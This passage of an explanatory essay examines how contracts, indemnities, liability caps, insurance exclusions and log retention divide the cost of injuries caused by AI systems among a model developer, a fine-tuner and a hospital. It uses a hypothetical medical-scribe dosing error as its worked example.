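| No cap or indemnity | Either | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Cap on both parties | Fine-tuner | 0.6 | 7.4 | 2 |
| Cap on both parties | Developer | 7.4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Cap, plus uncapped indemnity from the fine-tuner | Developer | 0 | 8 | 2 |

These figures assume that courts enforce the terms as written and apply the cap to contribution claims. Courts are often reluctant to read an indemnity as covering the indemnified company's own carelessness unless the wording is explicit. Anthropic's terms also exclude indirect losses, so a developer with the same terms might argue that it owed the fine-tuner nothing.

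A cap based on fees hurts small customers most, because their fees are low but their scribes can injure a patient as badly as a large company's. If the fine-tuner had paid $9m in fees, it could have recovered the developer's full $3m share.

An indemnity from a small company is weak because the company may be unable to pay. If the fine-tuner had only $1m, the developer would recover that and the hospital's $2m but still bear $7m.

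### Why developers cover copyright claims

Developers do accept one substantial risk on their customers' behalf, that of intellectual property claims over AI outputs. By the end of 2023, Anthropic had joined Microsoft, Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI, IBM and Google in offering protection against these claims, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Users of free versions generally didn't get it.

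This is a sensible division, because the developer chose the training data and customers can't inspect it. The same reasoning would support an indemnity for injuries caused by flaws in the original model. But the risk of injuries is harder for a developer to price, because their number and severity depend on how customers use the model. For example, the developer of the model behind an AI medical scribe can't control how carefully clinicians read the notes.

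Conditions like those in copyright indemnities could avoid that problem. OpenAI withdraws its protection for outputs if the customer disabled or ignored relevant safety features. Google Cloud limits its additional indemnity to listed services and, for some of them, to generally available versions of its models. A developer could similarly cover wrong doses only if the fine-tuner had retested the model and the hospital had kept its review step on. All three would then have a reason to take care.

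Conditions can also greatly reduce an indemnity's value. Anthropic's indemnity does not apply to the extent that a claim arises from a customer's changes to the service or from combining it with other companies' technology. Integrators mostly do that kind of combining, so the indemnity may protect them less than it first appears to.

### The integrator's squeeze

A&O Shearman's *AI and accountability* (2025) calls a company that builds on another's model the "squeezed middle". Its customers may demand firm commitments on copyright, privacy and the use of their data, but the company may not be able to get equivalent commitments from the model's developer, or the information it needs to satisfy customers and regulators.

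In the scribe example, the hospital might demand a full indemnity for injuries before signing. After a $10m injury, the fine-tuner would owe the hospital up to $10m and could recover at most $0.6m from the developer. The fine-tuner could refuse the indemnity and risk losing the sale, or agree and raise its price. A fine-tuner with few assets could agree easily, but the hospital would gain little.

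Software vendors can also pass the developer's terms on to their customers. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from three software contracts in which the buyer accepts the most current version of Anthropic's commercial terms and acknowledges that factual statements in outputs may be false and need checking. A large hospital group could refuse such a clause, but a small clinic might not realise that it had accepted terms Anthropic can later change.

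An integrator can face problems with repairs as well as money. Brown noted in 2023 that small British companies selling directly to customers might lack the power or access to address every risk, and that they needed ways to report problems to the supplier best placed to fix them. Anthropic's terms let customers send feedback but do not oblige Anthropic to act on it. A fine-tuner that found a dangerous flaw could therefore report it but have no contractual right to a repair.

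Engineers also pass responsibility along. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2023). Many did not see the questions in responsible AI guidelines as their job or within their power to address. Some thought the work belonged to people earlier or later in the supply chain. In a 2023 analysis that involved no interviews, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh argued that a company can often see only a short way along its own chain. Both papers predate most of the AI Act's duties, which may have changed attitudes.

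### Whether contracts find the cheapest division

There is a respectable argument for leaving all this to the companies. It draws on the economist Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). If one company can prevent a harm more cheaply than another, both can gain by having it do the work and sharing the saving. A court or legislature would only get in the way. The argument depends on four premises:

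1. The companies know the risks well enough to price them.
2. Neither company can simply impose its terms on the other.
3. Each company can pay what it has promised.
4. The contract does not harm anyone outside it.

The first premise is weak for AI. De Chiara and colleagues showed that a developer has little reason to invest in reliability that its customers can't see. In principle, a developer with an unusually safe model could prove it by offering a higher liability cap, since the promise would cost it less than it would cost a careless rival. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard caps depend on the customer's fees, not on the model's test results, so buyers can't use them to judge how safe a model is.

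A start-up that clicks to accept a developer's standard terms has less bargaining power than the developer. Anthropic, for example, can usually change its terms on 30 days' notice. But unequal power alone doesn't necessarily make the terms inefficient. Suppose a higher cap on the developer's liability would be worth $50,000 a year to a start-up that fine-tunes the model and would cost the developer $30,000. Even a dominant developer would gain by offering the higher cap for $40,000. Unequal power mainly affects how the two companies split the gain. The developer has no reason to make the offer, however, if customers don't notice the cap or can't estimate what it is worth, so poor information seems to be the more serious problem for safety.

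The premise that companies will pay what they owe fails for any company whose possible losses exceed its assets and insurance. A fine-tuner with $1m can sign a $10m indemnity that it has no realistic prospect of honouring. It may underbid a more careful competitor because it doesn't expect to pay the full cost of an accident.

Patients are not parties to the contract, so two companies could save money by skipping a precaution and leaving patients to bear the resulting harm. Liability law can correct this by making the companies compensate patients in full regardless of the contract, as the EU's Product Liability Directive does for the injuries it covers. The companies would then have good reason to look for the cheapest precaution. The case for using contracts to divide costs is therefore much stronger than the case for using them to replace liability.

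Other mandatory rules limit what the companies can agree between themselves. California law governs Anthropic's terms for customers outside Europe. Section 1668 of the state's Civil Code voids contracts that exempt someone from responsibility for their own fraud, wilful injury or violation of law. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the Supreme Court of California held that the section also bars contracts from limiting damages for wilful injury.

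Businesses can usually still limit what they owe each other for ordinary negligence, so the cap would probably be enforceable if nobody meant to harm the patient. It might not be if the developer had broken a safety statute, because the section also mentions negligent violations of law.

### Insurance and the new AI exclusions

Insurance can help a small company pay what it owes under an indemnity when it couldn't cover the amount itself. Insurers could also reward prevention by charging less to companies that test their products well. For now, many insurers seem more interested in avoiding the risk.

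According to the law firm Fenwick, ordinary insurance policies used to cover AI risks implicitly. A cyber policy could cover a data breach that involved AI, and technology errors-and-omissions insurance could cover faulty software. Insurers have begun to address AI explicitly, more often by excluding it than by covering it.

Many of the exclusions follow wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a part of the data company Verisk that drafts standard policies for American insurers. It introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurance Journal (2026) lists three:

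- one removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (such as defamation) from general liability policies;
- a narrower one removes only personal and advertising injury;
- one removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for products and completed work.

The last of these would exclude claims over a wrong dose from the fine-tuner's product cover. The insurer Berkley has also written an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect directors, professionals and managers of benefit plans. It applies to almost any use or development of AI, including a failure to spot AI-generated content from someone else. A fine-tuner whose policies contained both exclusions would have to claim on other policies. Jones Day's *Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) notes that cyber or property insurance may still cover some losses, such as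 business lost when a logistics platform fails. That insurance would not help much with an injured patient's claim.

Nobody has published a reliable count of how many policies contain these exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal in July that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the ISO wording. McMullin expected insurers to adopt it quickly but thought some would charge extra for AI risks instead. Rosanes (2026) reported in September, in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, that most insurers' wording still did not address AI, which could lead to disputes over claims.

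Insurers have reasons to be cautious about AI. AI-related lawsuits rose by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025, according to a study by the insurance broker Gallagher cited by Insurance Journal. One fault in a popular model could also produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once, and insurers prefer losses that are independent of each other. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO exclusions, argues that without them some underwriters would refuse to insure a company at all. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) worries about the effect on companies left without cover and proposes policies to build up an AI insurance market.

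The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that insurers at Lloyd's of London had begun offering policies, developed with the start-up Armilla, that cover losses from malfunctioning AI tools. A policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 per cent in initial tests to 85 per cent.

Take-up of AI-specific insurance appears to be low. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) cites Erin Kenneally as saying that most companies haven't bought it. This is weak evidence, because her company sells evidence about AI risks to insurers and benefits from the impression that the market is immature. Large developers have also struggled to insure themselves. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks, although one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower.

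There is little public evidence that premiums reflect safety work. Exclusions don't reflect it, because they apply equally to a company that retests its model and one that never does. Premiums based on test results could. The fine-tuner in the earlier example has a 10 per cent chance of causing $10m of harm and could halve that chance for $0.3m. Full cover would cost about $1m before the insurer's expenses, or $0.5m if the fine-tuner took the precaution. If the insurer could check that the work had been done, the $0.5m discount would more than pay for it.

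However, a fine-tuner with $1m in assets would probably not buy that policy voluntarily, because without insurance it has a 10 per cent chance of losing $1m, an expected loss of only $100,000. Someone else, such as the hospital, would have to require it.

### Access to logs

A company that has paid a patient still needs evidence to recover any of the money from the other companies involved. Piernot explains in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation legally required to account for a decision often lacks the records to reconstruct it. Business software commonly logs an AI service's inputs and outputs but omits the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the settings, so an investigator can't replay the error.

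Of the records needed for the scribe, the developer would hold those showing which version of its model had run, the fine-tuner would hold the prompts and the dose checker's settings, and the hospital would hold the clinician's corrections. Suppose the hospital paid the $10m and could prove the fine-tuner's fault but not the developer's. If the court split the loss 50 to 20 between the two remaining companies, the fine-tuner would pay $7.14m and the hospital $2.86m. The developer would avoid its $3m share because the evidence was in its own files or no longer existed.

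The problem gets worse over time because records may be deleted. When a customer's agreement ends, OpenAI deletes the customer's content within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep the data or the customer has agreed otherwise in writing. The AI Act's high-risk rules will require deployers to keep logs for at least six months, but a patient may take longer than that to discover an error and sue. The fine-tuner therefore needs to arrange longer storage before anything goes wrong, subject to the privacy rules on medical records.

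Where a dispute is resolved can also affect how much each company pays. Anthropic's terms send most disputes with customers to binding arbitration, in Dublin for European customers and in San Francisco for others. A patient who has signed no such agreement can go to court. If the developer in the example used similar terms, a court might put its share at 30 per cent, while an arbitrator who saw different evidence might put it at 10 per cent. Arbitration is usually private, so other companies learn little about how such losses are divided.

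Companies could prevent some of these disputes by specifying in their contracts which records each must keep, for how long, and who may see them after an injury. The contracts could also require a company that fails to produce a promised record to disprove the fault alleged against it. The EU's Product Liability Directive gives injured people a similar advantage when a defendant disobeys a disclosure order, but a hospital seeking contribution may have to negotiate for this in its contract.
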